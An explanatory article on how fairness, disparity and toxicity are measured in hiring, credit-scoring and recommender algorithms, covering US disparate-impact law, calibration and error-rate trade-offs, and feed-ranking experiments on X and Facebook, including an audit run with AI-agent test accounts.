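# Fairness, bias and toxicity in deployed recommender, credit-scoring and hiring algorithms: how they are defined and measured

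## How fairness, bias and toxicity are measured

Companies use algorithms to choose which posts and job adverts people see, which applicants an employer considers and who gets a loan. Researchers, regulators and courts have asked whether many of these algorithms are unfair, biased or toxic. Each of these words has several technical definitions, and a system can pass under one definition and fail under another, so the answer depends a good deal on what is measured and how.

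Recommender systems select and rank items for each user from a library too large to browse. Social media feeds work this way, as do the job sites and advertising systems that match vacancies to people. The ranking usually depends on predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, shares and similar behaviour that a company takes as signs of value. Hiring tools score, rank or filter applicants, for instance by comparing a résumé with a job description or marking a test, and a recruiter may then read only the top of the list. Credit models estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, mostly from their borrowing record. Lenders use the estimate to approve or refuse applications and to set interest rates.

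In each case, researchers study the deployed system, which includes the algorithm making decisions about real people and the users, customers and rules around it. A résumé score affects nobody until an employer picks a pass mark, and two employers who buy the same software but pick different pass marks will hire different people.

Such systems can deny people opportunities or expose them to harmful content. A person loses an opportunity when they don't get a job or loan, or never hear of a vacancy. To establish this harm, an analyst compares groups, since the complaint is that some people fare worse than others without good reason. For example, a hiring tool may reject women at twice the rate of men without producing any offensive text. Harmful content includes abuse, threats and encouragement of self-harm. Identifying it doesn't require comparing groups, because a feed that shows insults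 to all its users equally is still toxic.

The word "bias" is also confusing because it has a technical and an everyday meaning. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that in educational and psychological testing, a test is free of predictive bias if a given score means the same thing whatever group the candidate belongs to. In everyday argument, people call a system biased when one group does worse, which can easily happen with a test that has no predictive bias.

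### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is justified. If a lender approves 50% of men and 45% of women, the disparity is five percentage points. Discrimination is a legal conclusion, and American law has two main ways of establishing it. Both concern protected groups, which are people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race or age.

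Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait or a close proxy for it. For example, a credit model might use race as an input. Close proxies are harder to identify, since almost any fact about a person correlates a little with race, sex or age. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the final report from a law firm that tested the online lender's model over three years, gives a common criterion: a variable is a close proxy if its predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with the protected trait. The length of a person's credit history, for example, correlates with age, but it is probably not a close proxy if it also predicts repayment among people of the same age.

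Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more than another. European law calls a similar idea indirect discrimination. The American doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful.

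The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that a disparate impact claim now follows under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. Relman Colfax asked nearly the same questions about a credit model: whether it causes a disproportionate adverse impact, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. The last question matters more for software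 than it did for a diploma requirement, because a developer can train hundreds of variants of a model and compare them.

In the firm's experience with other credit models, it is not unusual to find a statistically and practically significant disparity for at least one protected group. Under its method, such a finding prompts a search for an alternative but does not by itself show a violation.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. It argued mainly that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent, and so push them to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Under the Office's reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks count as job related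 unless someone shows otherwise. The Justice Department presented the opinion as carrying out a presidential order against disparate-impact liability. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII, and that private claims and claims under state law remain available.

Credit rules have changed similarly. The CFPB (2026), the federal consumer finance regulator, amended the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the new text removes the "effects test" and states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, with effect from 21 July 2026. Two organisations challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued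 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them together with the Legal Defense Fund. These disputes concern who may sue over a disparity and what they must show, not how the disparity is calculated.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure of lost opportunity needs only a count of applicants and a count of successes in each group:

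selection rate = members of the group who get the favourable outcome ÷ members of the group in the pool

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass an employer's test, the selection rates are 60% and 42%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.70.

The four-fifths rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines as the EEOC (2024) applied them, federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. They generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

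The four-fifths rule allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of candidates unusual. Suppose that 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass. The ratio is 0.6, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.8, so the figure is nearly worthless as evidence. If a large employer instead passes 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, well above 0.8, but chance would almost never produce a gap of that size.

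The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. A screening test that passes 98% of one group and 92% of another has an impact ratio of 0.94, but it fails 2% of the first group and 8% of the second, which makes members of the second group four times as likely to fail. The four-fifths rule compares success rates, so it does not flag this disparity.

Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies look first at the "bottom line" of the whole selection process and usually leave its components alone if the overall result shows no adverse impact. A résumé filter that rejects many women could therefore escape attention if later interviews made up the difference. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not employers' duties under federal age and disability discrimination laws.

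The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use artificial intelligence. The commission has since begun withdrawing its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the commission's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC says the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

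### Calibration, error rates and why they conflict

An impact ratio covers everyone in the pool, regardless of whether they would have repaid the loan or done the job well. Calibration and error-rate balance take those outcomes into account. S is a person's score, and Y is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not.

Calibration means that people with the same score turn out the same way at the same rate, whatever their group. For groups A and B and every score s:

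P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version of calibration, in which the repayment rate shared by all groups at a given score must also equal that score, so about 80% of the people in each group who score 0.8 repay. Calibration matters in practice because without it, a lender would have a reason to treat two applicants with the same score differently by group.

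Error-rate balance means that people who would in fact repay, or do the job well, are treated alike on average, whatever their group. Chouldechova defines it at a cut-off t and asks for the same of people who would not repay:

P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, group A) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, group B)

P(S > t | Y = 0, group A) = P(S > t | Y = 0, group B)

If the lender approves everyone above the cut-off, the top line compares false negative rates (the share of good payers it refuses), and the bottom line compares false positive rates (the share of bad payers it approves).

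A small example shows how the measures can give different results. A lender uses a score to sort applicants into two bands, "80% likely to repay" and "20% likely to repay", and approves only the upper band. Each group has 100 applicants.

| | A, upper band | A, lower band | B, upper band | B, lower band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Would repay | 40 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Would not repay | 10 | 40 | 4 | 64 |
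| Lender's decision | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

The score is calibrated for both groups, since 80% of the people in each upper band would repay and 20% in each lower band. But the lender approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.4, which is half the four-fifths rule's threshold. Of the people who would repay, the lender approves 40 out of 50 in group A (80%) but only 16 out of 32 in group B (50%). Of those who would not repay, it approves 20% in group A and 6% in group B.

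The gap in this example arises because the groups have different base rates, not because anyone made a mistake. The base rate is the share of a group that would repay, which is 50% in A and 32% in B.

The point became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims were correct. The scores were approximately calibrated, and at cut-offs of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, high-risk defendants in both groups reoffended at about the same rate, but the error rates differed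 between the groups across the whole range of cut-offs. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white ones.

Her explanation is a single equation. Let p be the base rate and PPV the share of people above the cut-off who turn out as predicted (in lending, the share of approved borrowers who repay). With FPR and FNR for the two error rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

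For any classifier, it follows arithmetically that if two groups have the same PPV, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. In the lending example, PPV is 0.8 for both groups. The share of bad payers approved is the ratio of good to bad payers, times the ratio of bad to good payers among those approved, times the share of good payers approved. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.06 for group B. Calibration guarantees predictive parity when the score has only two bands. A finer score can be calibrated without having predictive parity, because the scores of people above the cut-off may be distributed differently in each group.

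Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without any cut-off. They asked for three things: calibration within each group, the same average score for good payers in both groups, and the same average score for bad payers in both groups. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reason fits in a few lines. Let x be the average score of good payers and y that of bad payers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

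p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation gives both groups the same p, unless 1 − x + y = 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, that exception requires x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score is never wrong. In the example, good payers' scores average 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and bad payers' scores average 0.32 in group A and 0.24 in group B.

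The lender could give good payers in group B the same 80% chance of a loan as those in A by also approving 48 of the 80 people in B's lower band, picked at random because the score does not distinguish between them. But then 42 of B's 68 bad payers would also get loans, and only 38% of B's borrowers would repay, compared with 80% of A's. B's approval rate would rise to 68%, and the impact ratio would be 0.74, with A now the disadvantaged group. Alternatively, the lender could approve only about 31 of the 50 people in A's upper band. Good payers in both groups would then have a 50% chance of a loan, and 80% of borrowers in both would repay, but bad payers in A would still be twice as likely to get a loan as bad payers in B, as the equation requires. Either repair also means applying a different rule to each group, which is fairly plainly disparate treatment. A less discriminatory alternative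 avoids this problem because it uses one model for everybody.

These theorems do not prove that disparities are inevitable or that nobody is at fault. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the three conditions can nearly hold if prediction is nearly perfect. If many good payers in group B sit in the lower band because the lender knows little about them, better information could move them up, and the gap would shrink. Base rates may also be misleading, because they come from records that may reflect unequal policing or omit people who have never received a loan. The theorems also do not establish which measure is preferable. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a measure either, and they observe that their result applies equally to human risk judgements.

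### Rankings: exposure and amplification

Feeds and job recommenders usually rank items rather than approve or refuse them, and the order matters because people look mostly at the top. Exposure is the amount of attention an item gets from its position. To measure a group's exposure, an analyst gives each rank a weight that decreases down the list, commonly 1/log₂(rank + 1), and averages the weights over the group's members.

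Suppose a recruiter's search returns ten candidates, with five men in the top five places and five women below them. All ten appear on the page, so the selection rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1. But with the logarithmic weights, the women receive only 54% of the men's exposure. How serious that is depends on whether the weights resemble the recruiter's behaviour. The exposure figure exaggerates the harm if the recruiter reads all ten résumés with care, and badly understates it if the recruiter stops at five.

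Calibration and balance also apply to rankings. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an advertising system that estimates how likely each user is to click. Calibration requires a given estimate to correspond to the same click rate among men and women. Balance requires that women who want to see an advert get the same average estimate as men who want to see it. A platform can satisfy calibration and still show a job advert less often to women who would like the job than to men who would.

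The usual measure for kinds of content is amplification, meaning how much more of a given kind a ranking algorithm shows than a baseline does. The baseline is usually a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

amplification = share of views under the ranking ÷ share of views under the baseline

If political posts make up 6% of what people see in the ranked feed and 4% in the chronological one, the amplification ratio is 1.5, or a 50% increase. Some researchers compare the number of political posts rather than their percentage, which can change the result. If a user sees 150 posts a day in the ranked feed or 100 in the chronological one, and 4% are political in both, the ranked feed shows six political posts a day and the chronological feed shows four. The chronological baseline is also a choice, and it favours accounts that post constantly, so a ranked feed with a ratio of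 1 matches the baseline but isn't necessarily neutral.

*Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the violative view rate, a measure that needs no baseline. The rate is the estimated percentage of all views on a platform that go to content that breaks the platform's own rules. It is useful for following one platform over time but much less useful for comparing platforms, since a company can lower its rate by relaxing its rules.

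### Toxicity scores

Nobody can read every post on a large platform, so researchers and companies measure toxicity with a classifier. A research team first collects thousands of comments, or many more, and asks several readers a question about each one, such as whether it is rude or disrespectful. If seven readers in ten answer yes, the comment gets the label 0.7. Some teams instead record only the majority answer, yes or no.

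The classifier learns from these labels. It converts a text into numbers, combines them using a large set of adjustable weights, and produces a figure s between 0 and 1. Training compares s with the label y and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, typically

penalty = −[y·log s + (1 − y)·log(1 − s)]

A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful. The classifier is trained on comments labeled by readers, with a penalty for scores that differ from the labels. Over many similar comments, the average penalty is smallest when the score matches the average label, so the score approximates the share of readers who would object.

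The toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to object, not how strongly, so a crude but harmless vulgarity can outscore a veiled threat that half the readers miss. The score also depends on which readers were recruited and what they were asked, because the classifier is trained on their answers. Classifiers make errors of their own, some of which affect particular groups of speakers more than others.

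To count the toxic posts in a feed, an analyst has to choose a cut-off and count the posts with toxicity scores above it. The choice can change which feed appears more toxic. Suppose the posts in one feed score 0.95, 0.20 and 0.15, and those in another score 0.60, 0.60 and 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first feed has one toxic post and the second has two. With a cut-off of 0.8, the first has one and the second has none. Careful analysts therefore report results at several cut-offs or give the average score alongside the count.

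### Ways of gathering evidence

Measuring a disparity does not show what caused it. If women see fewer adverts for engineering jobs, the cause may be the ranking algorithm, the advertiser's choice of audience, what women click on, or competition from other advertisers who want to reach them. Methods differ mainly in how many of these explanations they can rule out.

In a laboratory test, the developer or an outside researcher runs the model on a fixed set of inputs, away from real users. The tester can change one thing at a time, such as the name at the top of a résumé, so any systematic difference in the output must come from the model's response to that change. The test does not show how the output will affect people, because it includes no recruiter who might overrule the score and no real pool of applicants.

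Researchers can apply the method to a live platform by creating test accounts, often called sock puppets, with chosen traits and habits and recording what the platform shows them. If two sets of accounts differ only in their stated sex and see different jobs, the platform's handling of that detail is the likely cause, provided there are enough accounts to average out chance. But test accounts have little history and follow scripts, so they are a poor guide to how many real people have the same experience. Howard and colleagues also object on ethical grounds that real users may end up interacting with fake accounts.

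A paired trial sends matched cases through a real process. Researchers may send two equivalent applications under different names for the same vacancy, or run two job adverts at the same time with the same budget and target audience. The matching removes most other explanations for a difference in results, but it does not show which part of the process caused the difference. If applications with a female name get fewer replies, the cause may be the screening software or the recruiter, and a difference between adverts may come partly from other advertisers' bids.

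Company records cover real decisions about real people, so analysts can use them to measure how large a disparity is in practice. They compare outcomes between groups, usually after adjusting for legitimate factors such as income or experience. It is harder to establish what caused the disparity. If the records lack a factor that the company properly considered, the analyst will mistake its effect for discrimination. Conversely, adjusting for a factor that itself reflects discrimination, as past salary may, hides part of the harm. The records often omit race, so analysts estimate it from names and addresses.

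Access to the model as well as the records helps a great deal, because the analyst can change the model and see how the disparity changes. Relman Colfax had this access under an agreement between the lender Upstart and two advocacy groups, but it tested inputs only one at a time. Models of this kind can combine inputs internally into new variables, which may track a protected trait even if no single input does, and the firm could not rule this out.

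The remaining method is the randomised experiment on users, or A/B test. A platform randomly assigns users to different versions of its system and compares average outcomes. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the difference in outcomes estimates the effect of the version. Howard and colleagues see this ability to reveal causes as the key advantage of experiments over observing what users see and over self-reports, such as diaries or prompts that ask users what has just appeared in their feeds. They regard both of those methods as largely descriptive, though comparing results before and after a design change can still be informative.

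An experiment that replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one changes the whole order at once, so it cannot identify which part of the ranking caused an effect. The two groups also share a platform. If ranking rewards angry posts and users respond by writing more of them, those posts also reach the chronological group, and the comparison misses that part of the effect. Experiments are also expensive. The platform needs large amounts of data, specialist staff and testing software, which small services may not be able to afford, and outsiders generally need the company's cooperation. Howard and colleagues warn against generalising from one platform to others. Recommender systems use different signals and weight them differently, and each platform has its own users, some of whom look for harmful content whatever the algorithm does. The results also cover only the weeks in which the experiment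 ran.

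## What turning feed algorithms on and off has shown on X and Facebook

Researchers can test a feed algorithm by giving some users the ranked feed and others a chronological one. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, began such an experiment in 2016. Meta let academics run one on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, and in 2023 independent researchers ran one on X by paying users to change a setting. All three experiments found that ranking changes what people see, but their results on whether it changes what people think appear at first to conflict.

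### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced its ranked home timeline, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide, including nearly two million daily users, on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), a study led by Twitter's own researchers, compared this control group with a sample of 4% of the other users.

The study covered 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries and counted how many people in each group encountered the legislators' tweets between April and August 2020. A tweet counted as encountered if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. An amplification of 100% means that a party's tweets reached twice as large a share of the ranked group as of the control group. The measure doesn't show how much of anyone's feed those tweets filled. Ranked timelines keep people on the platform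 for longer, which probably raises the reach of most accounts, so the differences between parties are more informative than any one party's figure.

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than its left-wing counterpart; in Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gaps were widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

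The right's advantage disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians individually. Some reached fewer people under ranking and others reached up to 400% more, with no significant relation to party. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, even if that person sees several of its politicians. Suppose two politicians from one party reach the same 100 people in the chronological timeline, and ranking doubles each one's audience to 200. The party's reach doubles if they still share the same audience, but quadruples if their audiences no longer overlap. The party result therefore doesn't mean that the algorithm favoured the typical right-wing politician.

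The researchers also examined tweets linking to American news articles, and the result depended on which media bias ratings they used. Under one set, partisan sources gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained slightly more than the left. Under another, the clearest difference was that partisan left sources gained less.

Although Twitter assigned the groups at random, people in the control group still saw tweets shared by people with ranked timelines. The researchers expected this to make their estimates too small. Twitter also used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the algorithm under test kept changing. The study did not establish why the right gained more, though the parties may use Twitter differently.

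### Whether readers wanted the ranked tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked people whether they were glad to see particular tweets, which a tweet's reach does not show. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. A browser extension hid the timeline during collection. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

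The results are in standard deviations, which express a difference relative to the usual spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations moves a tweet from the middle of the range to about the 59th percentile. Ranked tweets were more partisan and expressed more hostility to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The largest differences were in anger, which was higher in ranked tweets by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets.

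For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. An overall satisfaction score would not have shown this difference. The ranked timeline therefore showed people political tweets they valued less, although Twitter's internal tests had found that it increased the time people spent on the platform.

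A likely reason is that people often reply to things they dislike. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, angry or not, and lingering on a tweet for two minutes or more. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study of 715 X users that compared posts with each user's answers to a questionnaire about personal values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than posts that matched them.

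Milli and colleagues asked participants about their feelings right after each tweet, and those feelings may have faded within minutes. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4, judge the tweets. Its labels gave broadly similar results, so the differences in content probably don't come from the participants' politics.

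### Switching the algorithm on and off

To test whether ranking has a lasting effect on opinions, researchers need to control people's feeds for longer. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this for an average of seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it. In total, 4,965 people completed surveys before and after the experiment. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

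Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the default ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created four groups: people who stayed on the ranked feed, people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched in each direction.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
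| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. People who switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had been using it all along. When people switched it on, a combined index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The index barely changed when people switched the algorithm off. The sample for switching off was about three times as large as the one for switching on, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the null result.

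Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarization). The shift in opinions seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and those from news organisations 58% less common. Although ranking amplified conservative posts more, liberal posts still outnumbered them in the ranked feed by about 33% to 17%, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

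Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from these accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them. The chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had used the chronological feed throughout. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

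The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because it didn't randomly assign which accounts people followed. Only about one participant in ten followed a conservative account even after switching the algorithm on, so new follows may account for only part of the effect. Participants had also chosen their original feeds. Those who used the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to be white. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who seek out a chronological feed may differ in traits that the survey did not measure, such as a desire for control. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people.

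### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's experiment tested only turning the algorithm off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a random sample of consenting users to chronological feeds around the 2020 American election and left the other consenting users on the default algorithms. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at the lead author's university.

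People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggests that the algorithms had been reducing both. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Facebook's algorithm was therefore better than the chronological feed at limiting content from untrustworthy sources but worse at limiting uncivil content. After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

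Two related experiments on Facebook also changed what people saw without measurably changing their attitudes. In a study of 23,377 users, Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Another team removed reshared posts, which greatly reduced political content from untrustworthy sources.

These null results are compatible with the findings on X, because Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched the algorithm off. Meta's users had used ranked feeds for years and kept their friends and followed pages during the experiment. Nobody has reported a test of switching the algorithm on for Facebook users, which would need people who had never used the ranked feed.

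The main criticism of the Meta study is that the company changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and the measures began around the start of November. A leaked congressional memo describes 12 of them, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. Some reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's estimate of the probability that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 70% likely to be hate speech would lose 70% of its distribution.

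Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that gap.

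A rough calculation suggests that the measures don't fully explain why the ranked feed had less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Suppose they lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% for the whole experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ranked feed would have had 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological one, which is still 22% less. This assumption favors the critics' explanation, because the measures covered only part of the experiment. But the figures can't be combined exactly, because one study defines untrustworthy content by outside ratings of news outlets and the other by reports against the user who posted it. The measures probably narrowed the gap in uncivil content. The ranked feed contained more of it than the chronological one even though the measures demoted likely hate speech there, so the usual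 gap may have been larger.

Guess and colleagues had already cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science*, which had published the paper, printed the critics' letter in 2024 with an editorial about the problem. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, reported that the editors wanted the caveat to get more attention than such letters usually do.

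The dispute shows a weakness of experiments that depend on a platform's cooperation. The academics registered their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. Meta did not pay the lead academics, and they controlled the final wording, but the project's independent evaluator still called the arrangement "independence by permission", according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Independent researchers have a similar problem, since X could have changed its ranking in the summer of 2023 without Gauthier and colleagues knowing. Facebook has changed considerably since 2020, and Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

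Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, give another reason for caution about the null result. Iyer had worked at Meta for more than four years, partly on the social effects of its algorithms. They argue that political attitudes are usually too stable to respond when only one source of information changes for three months. They recommend also asking people about particular experiences with content, much as Milli and colleagues did. The results on X fit this argument, since opinions on current events changed while party loyalties did not. However, experiments that re-ranked hostile posts on X have found that affective polarization can change.

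Experiments on individuals also miss any change in what politicians and publishers write, because that change reaches both the treatment and control groups. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are poorly suited to studying outcomes such as the polarisation of a whole society, because participants influence one another.

### AI agents as test accounts

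Experiments with volunteers are slow and expensive, and the effects of a person's age, politics and habits are hard to separate. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the volunteers with 1,120 accounts run by AI agents. Each agent used a language model, GPT-4o, to read posts and decide whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers wrote 14 personas from census and political survey data and gave each one 80 accounts.

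The agents browsed X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the American presidential election. Every account used both feeds, with four sessions a day on each, so the researchers could compare the feeds within the same account. They counted a post as toxic if Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scored it above 0.5. A language model labelled political and polarising posts.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in ranked feed, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
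|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but the 39.2% rise only takes them from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Only left-leaning accounts saw this increase. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a similar imbalance in the study of 715 real users and their values, which makes it less likely that the agents' result is only an artifact of GPT-4o. The tilt towards right-leaning posts also matches the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected. This tilt appeared for both left-leaning and right-leaning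 accounts, so the algorithm doesn't seem to be simply giving users the politics they prefer.

The agents also made it possible to change a user's apparent identity without changing their behaviour. Within each persona, some accounts had a different age, a name suggesting a different gender, or an internet address in a different place, but the agent's instructions stayed the same. Averaged across personas, these changes had little effect. Two of 18 estimates were statistically significant, but neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gender had no significant average effect on any kind of content.

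When the researchers looked at each persona separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Some effects were positive and others negative, so they cancelled out in the average. Joint tests also indicated that the effects were not all zero. An audit that reports only averages could therefore miss unequal treatment of particular kinds of user. But each persona had only 20 accounts per condition, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory. The results are evidence that X's algorithm responds to such details in some cases, but they are much weaker evidence about who gains or loses.

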